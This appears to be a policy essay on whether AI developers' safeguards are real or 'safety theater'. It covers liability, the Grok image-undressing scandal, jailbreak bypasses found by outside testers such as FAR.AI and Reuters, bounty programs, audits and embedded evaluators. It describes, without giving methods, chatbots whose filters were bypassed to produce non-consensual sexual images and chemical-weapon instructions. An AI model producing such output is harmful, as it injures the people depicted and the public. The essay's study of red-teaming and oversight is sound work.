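Openness about weak safeguards protects a company better against a charge of deception. In October 2026, eight US states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without foundation that its products were safe. The states point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, and cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. A confident safety claim looks worse when the safeguard is easy to get around, and a company that had plainly described the weakness would have a much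 better answer to the accusation.

A developer that warns of a risk also admits that it knew about the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which nonprofit groups accuse several developers of "knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity". A developer's own warnings are useful evidence in such a lawsuit.

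A company worried about being accused of either hiding flaws or knowingly shipping them has an incentive to admit weakness only in general terms. A statement that no safeguard is perfect makes it harder to accuse the company of deception, and it doesn't prove that the company knew about any particular flaw. Regulators and customers would learn more from a specific admission, but a plaintiff's lawyer would also find it more useful.

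#### Choosing not to look

Enforcement creates a similar problem, because a developer that monitors accounts collects evidence of what it knew. In a case over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make in Doe's lawsuit, because she says that she told the company about the user and that it acknowledged her report.

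If courts punish companies for ignoring what they know but excuse them for what they never looked for, a company can reduce its legal risk by monitoring less. Its usage policy would then forbid harmful conduct that the company has a financial reason not to notice. Courts could largely remove this incentive by also asking what a careful company would have looked for.

### Could insurers reward real safeguards?

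Liability insurance could, in theory, give developers a reason to improve safeguards before anyone is hurt. An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents wants to know how likely they are, and can charge less if the safeguards are strong. If a policy covers $100 million of damage and weak safeguards mean a 2% chance of a full payout each year, the insurer's expected cost is $2 million a year. If strong safeguards reduce the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $500,000. The insurer could then offer a discount of up to $1.5 million a year, which would give the developer a financial reason to spend up to that amount on the improvement.

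The discount would reward safeguards that work only if the insurer tested them or hired someone who could. Otherwise the insurer would have to rely on the company's own description, as an official might. Insurers usually set prices from long records of past claims, and the lawsuits over chatbots are too recent to provide such a record. The most serious misuse could also cause far more damage than any policy covers, so the insurer would ignore losses above its limit, as the developer might.

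The contract terms that Newman and Sawicki found could also weaken the incentive. An insurer saves as much when a waiver stops an injured customer from collecting as when a filter prevents the accident. If the waiver is cheaper, the insurer has reason to ask for it instead of the filter. If waivers and caps blocked four-fifths of the expected payouts in the example above, strong safeguards would save the insurer only $300,000 a year. Insurance would do most to improve safeguards against harm to strangers, whose claims a usage policy can't waive, if courts hold developers liable for such harm.

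### What a policy can still do

Developers probably don't write usage policies only to shift blame, because they also need them for harms that no filter can recognize. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email, which may look identical to a legitimate one. A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell the two apart. A usage policy can still forbid the fraud, and the developer can enforce the policy if a victim complains or the account's other activity reveals the purpose.

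A written rule also makes it easier to remove a customer. Without one, a business that had paid for access could complain that the developer had cut it off arbitrarily. Honest customers can also use the rule to see where the limits are, including companies that build their own products on the model and have to decide what to allow. These benefits don't depend on whether the developer could win damages in court.

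Developers can also make enforcement useful to outsiders by publishing threat reports, as OpenAI does. Hostile users rarely keep to one platform, and the reports can help other companies and governments look for them elsewhere. A company that only wanted to shift blame to its users would gain little from investigating them and publishing the results, except perhaps good publicity.

The number of accounts a developer closes is a poor measure of how seriously it enforces its rules. Ten thousand closures could mean that it removed 10,000 misusers, or that 1,000 people each opened ten accounts. The number could also rise because misuse increased, even if the developer caught the same share as before. Better measures would be how many credible complaints the developer received, how many led it to restrict an account, and how long that took. Doe says that in her case OpenAI had the complaint and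 a rule to act on, but left the account open.

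## Safety theater

An unenforced rule may protect a company in court, but it can also comfort people who know that the rule exists and assume somebody applies it. Critics call such measures safety theater. People often use the phrase as a mere insult, so it needs a definition that some weak safeguards would fail to meet. A safeguard is safety theater if three things are true:

1. It prevents little harm.
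2. Its maker has reason to know this.
3. The maker keeps it because it reassures other people.

The third condition is the hardest to establish because it concerns motive. One test is whether the company would have a reason to keep the safeguard if the safeguard no longer reassured anyone. The company would still want a filter that stops attackers and need one that the law requires, but it would have no reason to keep safety theater.

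### Schneier's "security theater"

Bruce Schneier, the security writer whose blog reported the bypass of Fable 5, coined the term "security theater" in a 2003 book. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure". One of Schneier's examples is the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the September 11 attacks.

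This essay partly defends such measures, which Schneier had often dismissed as a waste. In a maternity ward he saw that every baby wore an electronic bracelet that set off an alarm if the baby was taken through a door. Abductors had taken about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very few abductions. But mothers worried whenever a doctor took the baby away, and a cheap bracelet calmed a fear much larger than the danger. The bracelets also protected the hospital from lawsuits, since a jury would respond to a weeping mother as well as to statistics.

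Schneier thinks reassurance is worthwhile when it brings people's sense of danger closer to the real danger. Suppose people believe a product has a one-in-100 chance of causing a disaster, and the true chance is one in 10,000. A measure that corrects their estimate helps them make better decisions, even if it doesn't make the product any safer. But Schneier says politicians and companies usually use theater to make people feel safer than they are.

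Even justified reassurance can become misleading. In *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, Glaskowsky (2008) reports that someone in the audience at one of Schneier's talks objected that people who feel reassured will underestimate the danger if it grows. This is a serious problem for AI because new models can do more than old ones, and people who were rightly reassured by a filter on last year's model may feel just as safe with this year's.

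Theater also lasts longer in some fields than in others. *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) argues that people notice when they feel safer than they are if they have seen enough successes and failures and aren't too emotional about the subject. They soon learn whether a new burglar alarm works, because burglaries are common. They can't judge an antiterrorism system if there were no attacks before or after it was introduced. By this reasoning, the public should quickly find out about a useless filter on fake intimate images, but a useless filter on biological weapons could go unnoticed for years. Outside testers partly solve this problem by deliberately trying to make safeguards fail.

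### Weak safeguards that aren't theater

A company may do only what the law requires or its budget allows, and describe it accurately. For example, a developer might attach a metadata record to its images because Chinese law requires one. The record is easily lost or deliberately removed, but including it isn't safety theater if the developer does so to comply with the law rather than to reassure people.

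Other safeguards fail even though their makers had good reason to expect them to work. If a lab tests a filter carefully and attackers defeat it within a week of release, the lab has made a mistake, but the filter wasn't safety theater. It becomes theater if the lab then keeps it unchanged because removing it would look bad.

A bluff prevents some harm because people believe in it, so it isn't theater. A shopkeeper's dummy camera may deter thieves as well as comfort customers. A student may write her own essay because she thinks her teacher can detect ChatGPT's watermark, even if the teacher has no access to the detector. But a bluff stops working on anyone who learns the truth, so a lab that publishes its safeguard's weaknesses can bluff only people who haven't read about them.

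### Theater without a cynical planner

An organization can meet the third condition and produce theater even if everyone in it is honest. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organizations adopt departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organization to have them. The usual theory had been that organizations have them to coordinate the work. Meeting the expectation brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the new department does anything useful.

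The rules an organization is expected to follow often get in the way of its work. Refusing to follow them would lose it support. Admitting that they don't fit what it does would damage its standing, and promising to reform later would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. According to Meyer and Rowan, organizations usually resort to decoupling, keeping the formal rules but letting daily work depart from them. To hide the gap, they avoid close inspection and play down data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore figures on cure rates. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent".

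Decoupling is likely at AI labs because nobody can easily count the accidents that a safety team prevented. Suppose a lab's safety team tests each model and reports honestly, while its product team sets the release date months ahead. The testers report an easy bypass, and the product team reads the report, adds a sentence about known limitations and ships on schedule. Nobody has lied, but the testers' careful work did not affect the release. If the lab then tells regulators about its thorough testing, the testing has become theater, though nobody planned it. The developer that told FAR.AI a severe bypass was "not on our roadmap" may have worked like this.

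#### When courts accept the appearance

After Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964, American employers set up grievance procedures, written policies and equal-opportunity offices. Some measures worked, such as hiring goals with timetables, but others, such as diversity training, did little. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the mere presence of these structures as a sign that the employer hadn't discriminated.

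*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used 989 opinions to compare the effects of structures that judges had examined and found adequate with those of structures that judges had relied on without checking whether they worked. Each unchecked structure reduced the employee's odds of at least a partial victory by about two-thirds, and each approved structure reduced them by about 70%. An employee with an otherwise even chance of winning would have about a 25% chance with one unchecked structure and 23% with one approved structure. Employers therefore did almost as well with a policy the judge had not checked as with one the judge had examined and approved.

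Judges may have decided the case first and cited the policy afterward, and written opinions can't rule this out. But the pattern held when Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge, and also in rulings where the law barred judges from drawing inferences in the employer's favor. Even if the policies changed no judge's mind, employers who read these opinions would learn that an ineffective policy might protect them.

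AI labs could benefit in the same way if courts and regulators ask only whether a lab has a safety framework, a review board or a filter. The danger is greatest for measures that outsiders can't test. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when ruling on something they couldn't observe. An outsider can attack a classifier and count its failures, but can't easily find out whether a safety committee has ever delayed a release.

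### Can an openly weak safeguard be theater?

A safeguard can be theater for the public even when the lab has published its weaknesses, because it can still reassure the many people who never read the technical documents. Experts who do read them can see the same safeguard as a minimal measure whose limits the lab has disclosed.

Where the lab admits the weakness affects how many people learn of it. Most people who read a safety claim will also see its limits if the warning appears beside it, but if the claim is in the launch announcement and the warning is on page 200 of a technical document, far more people will see the claim than the warning.

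Candor can also reassure people, because it makes a lab look honest. AI labs regularly say that no safeguard is perfect and seem to suffer little for it, although Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to lose standing if they admitted that their rules didn't fit their work. The statement may have become one of the formalities that people expect from a responsible lab.

OpenAI published figures showing how badly rewording weakens its text watermark. An admission that specific is harder to dismiss as a formality, because it gives critics evidence to use against the company. The watermark may prevent little harm while so few people can use the detector. But OpenAI turned it on by default only where European law requires a mark, so it is closer to honest, minimal compliance than to safety theater.

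### Grok's image editing

The restrictions on Grok's image editing in January 2026 are a harder case, because X and xAI changed them in stages and under pressure. The social network X and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which developed Grok, both belonged to Elon Musk. On December 29, 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, Newswav reports. People used it to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

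The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 of the images and judged 12,995 of them sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the group's estimate that about three million of all 4.6 million images were sexualized. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that Grok produced them in 11 days and that about 23,000 of the images showed children. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, which covered only images of women.

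#### What regulators asked for and what the companies did

The French government called the content clearly illegal on January 2. Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that the images of minors also appeared to break Grok's own usage policy. The next day, Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) reported that a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting British users, but did not demand a particular fix.

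On the day of the deadline, X limited image replies from Grok's public account to paying subscribers, but everyone could still alter photographs with X's editing button or on the separate Grok app and website. Over the next three days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On January 14, the companies announced technical limits to stop X users from using Grok to undress real people in images. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

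The January 14 limits had some effect. A Reuters report, also published as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, found that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of sexualized images. But Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters still got them from the chatbot, even after warning it that the people shown did not consent. According to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in Reuters' first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance in samples this small. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's systems refused comparable requests, so the weakness was avoidable.

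#### Was it theater?

The January 9 paywall comes closest to safety theater. The companies had left other free ways to alter photographs in their own products, so they had every reason to know that the paywall would prevent little. It is less clear that they chose it to reassure people, because a paywall also brings in money and makes users easier to identify. If X hoped to satisfy Ofcom, it failed within three days. The large counts of images come from the days before the paywall, so they don't measure its effect.

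The January 14 limits did prevent harm, since a fake image posted publicly can humiliate someone in front of thousands of people. But governments seem to have trusted the companies' promises more than the private chatbot's behavior justified. The Philippines lifted its block on January 21 after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia restored access two days later after X announced more safety measures. Both decisions came before Reuters published its results on February 3. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

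The companies had acted most effectively where Ofcom had power. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that in February Ofcom found it had no jurisdiction over xAI itself in this investigation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that British law restricts action against standalone chatbots. This pattern doesn't establish the companies' motive, because a company would have cleaned up X's public posts and neglected the private chatbot whether it cared only about satisfying Ofcom or was dealing with the most visible harm first.

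X's risk reports are better evidence of decoupling. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the chatbot that caused the scandal, although X had built it into the service. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

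Ofcom got a quicker result when it reported a specific failure to X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and that X fixed the problem immediately. This flaw wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and by mid-October Ofcom had still made no finding about the intimate images. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that one victim, the Labour MP Jess Asato, wants a court order for permanent safeguards rather than a company's promise.

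### When a release depends on the safeguards

Safety theater is more dangerous when the safeguard is the main reason for believing that a model is safe to release. Until spring 2025, AI companies generally argued that their models couldn't give dangerous help with biological weapons. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might be able to help extremists build such weapons. Their case for release now depended on the claims that filters would block the dangerous answers and that security would keep criminals from stealing the weights.

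The companies published very different amounts of evidence about their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their classifiers and gave reasonably good evidence that these resisted attack, but neither made a complete argument that its models were safe. Google DeepMind published almost nothing about its safeguards, and didn't even specify that its classifiers blocked dangerous answers. xAI announced filters against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were. It also said its model answered only 1% of harmful requests under attack, yet the model would answer direct questions about making a nerve agent. xAI may have intended its filters to be narrow enough to allow such questions.

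A company can keep quiet about a safeguard that works, so opacity doesn't prove theater. In July 2026 FAR.AI found no universal biology bypass for the four companies' newer models, but Grok 4.5 was still easy to break in chemistry, which xAI had said its filters covered. These results don't show whether the 2025 claims were true of the models on sale then. But outsiders could hardly have predicted the results from a bare announcement of filters, because it would have looked the same whether or not the filters worked.

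Anthropic said it was highly protected against most attackers who might steal its model weights, including organized criminals. But its security standard excluded employees who had access to the relevant systems or could request it, and Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. The original standard may have been unrealistic, in which case changing it openly was better than pretending to meet it. Even so, the change allowed Anthropic to meet its standard with less protection than it had first promised.

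### Is the charge fair?

A lab can hardly refute an accusation of safety theater, because a determined critic can call a weak safeguard theater and a strong one good publicity. Meyer and Rowan's theory makes the accusation even harder to refute, since the critic no longer has to find anyone who meant to deceive. The three conditions help somewhat, because they let a lab defeat the charge by showing that its safeguard prevents substantial harm, whatever the lab's motive. A critic who wouldn't accept any such evidence isn't making a factual claim.

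The charge of safety theater can also be premature, because labs learn by releasing imperfect safeguards. Today's best defenses improved a lot in use, which a critic who judged only their first versions would have missed. But a company learns from a release only if it studies the results. People reported cases of Grok undressing women in May 2025, seven months before the flood of such images, yet X never assessed the problem in its risk reports.

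Ridicule may also discourage useful partial measures. A lab that expects mockery for a removable watermark may ship no watermark, and one that is criticized for every weakness it discloses may stop disclosing them. A measure that a company adopts for show may also become effective later. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), which discusses Edelman's book on civil rights law, leaves open under what conditions symbolic structures might work. A safety team hired to please regulators may include people who want to do the job properly, and they could gain influence after an accident.

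Critics of "safetywashing", a term modeled on greenwashing, reply that token measures can weaken the demand for real ones. They argue that governments and companies now feel obliged to mention safety but not to do much about it. One of their examples is the Paris AI summit of February 2025, whose final statement discussed safety in only one paragraph. It presented "Trust and Safety" as a way to secure the benefits of AI and mentioned only a few risks.

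Some critics also think that outsiders are too lenient with labs because they know and like the employees. Those employees may be sincere, but they work under commercial pressure, and their essays and reports require little sacrifice from the lab. These critics would give credit for acts that require more, such as letting outside evaluators publish without the lab's approval or reporting an accident before anyone else discovers it. They concede that public pressure can make labs more secretive, especially if the most open labs face the most pressure.

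Critics can reduce this risk by attacking exaggerated claims rather than useful measures. X's January 14 limits were worth having, and they would have prevented just as much harm if the companies had also said that Grok's private chatbot could still produce such images. Malaysia and the Philippines could then have considered the remaining danger before restoring access.

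## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

If a critic calls a safeguard theater and the lab calls it the best available, a successful bypass doesn't settle their argument, because both expected it. An observation is evidence about a developer's motives only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another.

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes between two explanations. It is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Somebody will almost certainly bypass a visibly weak safeguard, whatever the developer's reason for shipping it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the bypass shouldn't change anyone's mind about that reason. A developer turning down a better filter that was free would be much more informative. If a developer that ships safeguards for show is ten times as likely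 to do this as one limited by technology, the ratio is 10.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the behavior that each explanation makes more likely. These are tendencies, so a single exception wouldn't refute an explanation.

| Observation | Technical limits | Casual misuse | Regulatory signaling | Commercial cost | Shifting blame | Safety theater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue and false positives the lab accepts | Substantial, if they buy real protection | Modest | Only as much as officials notice | Very little | Very little | Very little |
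| Time to fix a public bypass | Short if a fix exists | Short, since anyone can copy it | Short once officials hear of it | Short if the fix is cheap | Short once the lab could be liable | Long unless the press notices |
| What strength follows | Danger, where protection is feasible | Harms that casual users can cause | What officials watch | What customers tolerate | Where lawsuits are likely | Publicity |
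| Differences between jurisdictions | Few | Few | Stronger where a new law is likely | Stronger where a law also binds rivals | Follow liability law | Follow public concern |
| Timing | After research advances | After casual misuse appears | While a law is under debate | When a law takes effect or costs fall | After lawsuits and rulings | After scandals |
| Access for independent testers | Wide | Wide | Wide where results will impress | Wide if it is cheap | Narrow, because findings create a record | Narrow |
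| Lobbying on a binding minimum | For a feasible one | For a modest one | Against | For one that also burdens rivals | For one that limits liability | Against one with real tests |
| Adoption once a better safeguard is cheap | Fast | Fast if it deters more people | Slow unless officials ask | Fast | Slow unless courts expect it | Slow |
| Internal documents | Failed attempts to do better | Estimates of how many people give up | Officials' likely reactions | Forecasts of lost sales | Legal exposure | Public reaction, with little about harm |

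Whether a developer adopts an easy and inexpensive improvement is especially informative, because difficulty and expense can't explain a failure to adopt it. A developer that had been waiting for a practical solution should adopt it quickly, while one that only wants to reassure people has no reason to do so until they notice the weakness. A public bypass of DeepSeek's previous model still worked on its new one, which counts against DeepSeek because checking for it would have taken little time.

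A lab that accepts lost revenue and many false positives from its safeguards probably doesn't have them just for show, but it may be responding either to the danger or to fear of the government. To tell which, an outsider would need to see how the lab handles a serious but obscure danger, or a trivial bypass that made headlines. Biology is a poor test because it is both among the gravest dangers and among the most closely watched.

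Signaling and simple compliance with a law both produce differences between countries, but the timing of a safeguard can tell them apart. A developer that hopes to head off a law has to act while politicians are still debating it, while one that only wants to comply can wait for the deadline.

Lobbying is harder to interpret. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, and Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash, according to Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety training program MATS. The testimony fits the liability explanation, but almost any company would like protection from ruinous lawsuits, even one with excellent safeguards. Anthropic's opposition could come from principle or from confidence that its rivals had more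 to fear from such lawsuits.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, can combine such observations. For example, four explanations might each start with a 25% probability: technical limits, casual misuse, regulatory signaling and safety theater. If a lab then leaves a public bypass open for six months, each explanation's new probability is its starting probability times the likelihood of that delay if the explanation is true, divided by the sum of these products for all four.

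If the four explanations start out equally probable, at 25% each, and the delay has a likelihood of 0.2 under technical limits, 0.8 under theater, 0.3 under casual misuse and 0.4 under signaling, then multiplying each likelihood by 0.25 and adding the results gives 0.425. The delay therefore raises the probability of theater to 0.2/0.425, or 47%, and lowers that of technical limits to 0.05/0.425, or 12%.

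Now suppose the lab publishes detailed failure rates for the same safeguard. A lab that ships safeguards only for show is unlikely to do this, so the table below assigns publication a likelihood of 0.05 under that explanation.

| Explanation | At the start | Likelihood of the delay | After the delay | Likelihood of published failure rates | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | 25% | 0.2 | 12% | 0.5 | 27% |
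| Casual misuse | 25% | 0.3 | 18% | 0.5 | 41% |
| Regulatory signaling | 25% | 0.4 | 24% | 0.2 | 22% |
| Safety theater | 25% | 0.8 | 47% | 0.05 | 11% |

Theater goes from the most probable explanation to the least probable, and casual misuse becomes the most probable. Casual misuse was never the best explanation of the delay, but it fits both observations fairly well.

All of these inputs are judgments. Publishing failure rates can reassure people, so a reader might think a lab engaged in theater has a 0.2 chance of doing it. With that change alone, the probability of theater would be 33%, slightly above the 31% for casual misuse. Two people can follow the rule correctly and still disagree, but they can see which number they disagree about.

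The rule also assumes that the second observation doesn't depend on the first. If a lab published its failure rates only because the open bypass had embarrassed it, the publication is weaker evidence. Leaving out an explanation also distorts the answer. The example omits commercial cost, which could explain a six-month delay well, so the 47% for theater is too high if cost is a plausible explanation.

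A more basic problem is that the calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but a lab can have several motives at once. The safety team may want to stop casual misusers, the policy staff may want something to show officials, and the finance department may insist that the safeguard cost very little. The percentages then make more sense as the probability that each motive was the one whose absence would have changed the decision.

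### Applying the predictions

The cases in earlier sections favor different explanations, and each lacks some evidence that only the company is likely to have.

| Case | What the evidence favors | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's classifiers at launch | A response to danger, because Anthropic accepted many false positives before any order | Internal discussion of how officials would react |
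| Fable 5's extra cyber classifier | Government pressure, because Anthropic considered the blocked behavior harmless | How many dangerous requests it stops |
| OpenAI's text watermark | Commercial cost at first, then legal compliance | Whether people leave when OpenAI marks their text |
| Cyber filtering on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 | Commercial cost, because both companies ran effective biology filters | How many harmless requests a stricter cyber filter would block |
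| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's hosted service | Neglect, which counts against a serious effort to deter casual misuse | Whether DeepSeek tested the old bypass before release |
| Grok's image restrictions | Pressure from governments, because the changes followed it | The effect of each restriction, and why the companies chose it |

None of these conclusions is secure, since the missing evidence could change any of them.

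### Testing with and without safeguards

To judge whether a safeguard prevents harm, an outsider needs to know what the model could do without it. If a protected model completes only 5% of a set of dangerous tasks, its safeguards may be blocking the rest, or the model may be unable to do them anyway.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing each model twice. One test uses a version that never refuses, to estimate what an attacker could do after fully bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. The other uses the version customers get, with its refusal training and filters. Developers sometimes train a model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, so they may have to build the unrestricted version specially.

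How much a weak safeguard matters depends on what the model can do without it. If the unrestricted model has no dangerous abilities, weak refusals do little harm today, but they are a warning because the next model may be more capable. If the unrestricted model is dangerous and the safeguards fail, Bowen and colleagues think the developer should strengthen them before releasing the model in any form. A developer that has seen both results and releases the model anyway can't say it misjudged the danger.

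Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that few developers published results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but didn't specify how often it refused or report how the protected version performed. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Meta gave one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's document for V3 contained no safety evaluation. Outside evaluators also tested mostly protected versions, possibly because they couldn't get access to unprotected ones. These reports predate the stronger classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced later that year.

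The second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models required developers to compare risk with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require developers to give both results to approved government bodies, which could see details too dangerous to publish.

In paired tests, testers may fail to draw out everything the unrestricted model can do, and they can't try every possible bypass of the protected one, so both results are minimum estimates of the danger. The tests also don't show how many ordinary people give up after a refusal.

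### Rules for reporting bypasses

How quickly a developer fixes a bypass is useful evidence, but outsiders rarely know when the developer first heard about it. As of August 2026, according to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting bypasses. Both ran bounty programs that paid researchers for finding bypasses related to CBRN weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a nondisclosure agreement and accept the company's own grading of their findings. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from disclosing bypasses without its consent, even after it had fixed them.

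Other developers offered less. Google had buttons for flagging a bad answer but no way to describe the method that produced it, and said that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal bypass, included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is a single report, and the company may have acted on it without answering.

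Anthropic is more open about cyber bypasses of Fable 5 than about biology bypasses. Anyone can report a cyber bypass without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk, since Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the government shut the model down. The difference could also have an innocent explanation, since a leaked biology bypass could do irreversible damage. But that risk justifies secrecy mainly while the bypass still works, and Anthropic's restriction continued after the fix.

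Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose that developers let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at once, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Each developer would publish its rubric for grading severity, keep its reporting channel open all year, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. If managers overruled the expert, the developer would include the overrides in published statistics.

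Their longer-term proposal is a clearinghouse that receives reports, grades them, notifies every affected developer and publishes how long each takes to fix its model. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the center, though it depends on developers choosing to respond.

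The published times would let outsiders test several predictions at once, including whether a developer fixes dangerous bypasses faster than famous ones and whether it speeds up only after a journalist calls. The two people who made the proposal have an interest in it, since both find bypasses and would benefit from clearer rights and better pay. Delayed publication also has a drawback, because customers would keep using a model without knowing about a flaw that its developer and several researchers knew about.

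### Audits

Bypass reports show what a company did after it heard of a problem, and an auditor could also investigate why. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Besides testing models, the auditors would see records of decisions and interview staff. They could find out, for instance, whether a safety team recommended a stronger filter and, if so, who rejected it.

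The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The lowest of its four levels matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly assess a particular system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, an audit can catch honest mistakes and some exaggeration, but a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

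Auditors also have motives, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

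On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). They pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

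#### Anthropic

Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions the six evaluators publish, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

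METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

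A redaction is weak evidence of motive, because honest and evasive companies would both want to protect trade secrets. But the right to disclose redactions helps over time, because readers could see if a company kept removing evidence about one particular safeguard, and would at least know to be suspicious about that safeguard.

#### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms some of them published fall well short of that promise.

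Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce controls the rest of its report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

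Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

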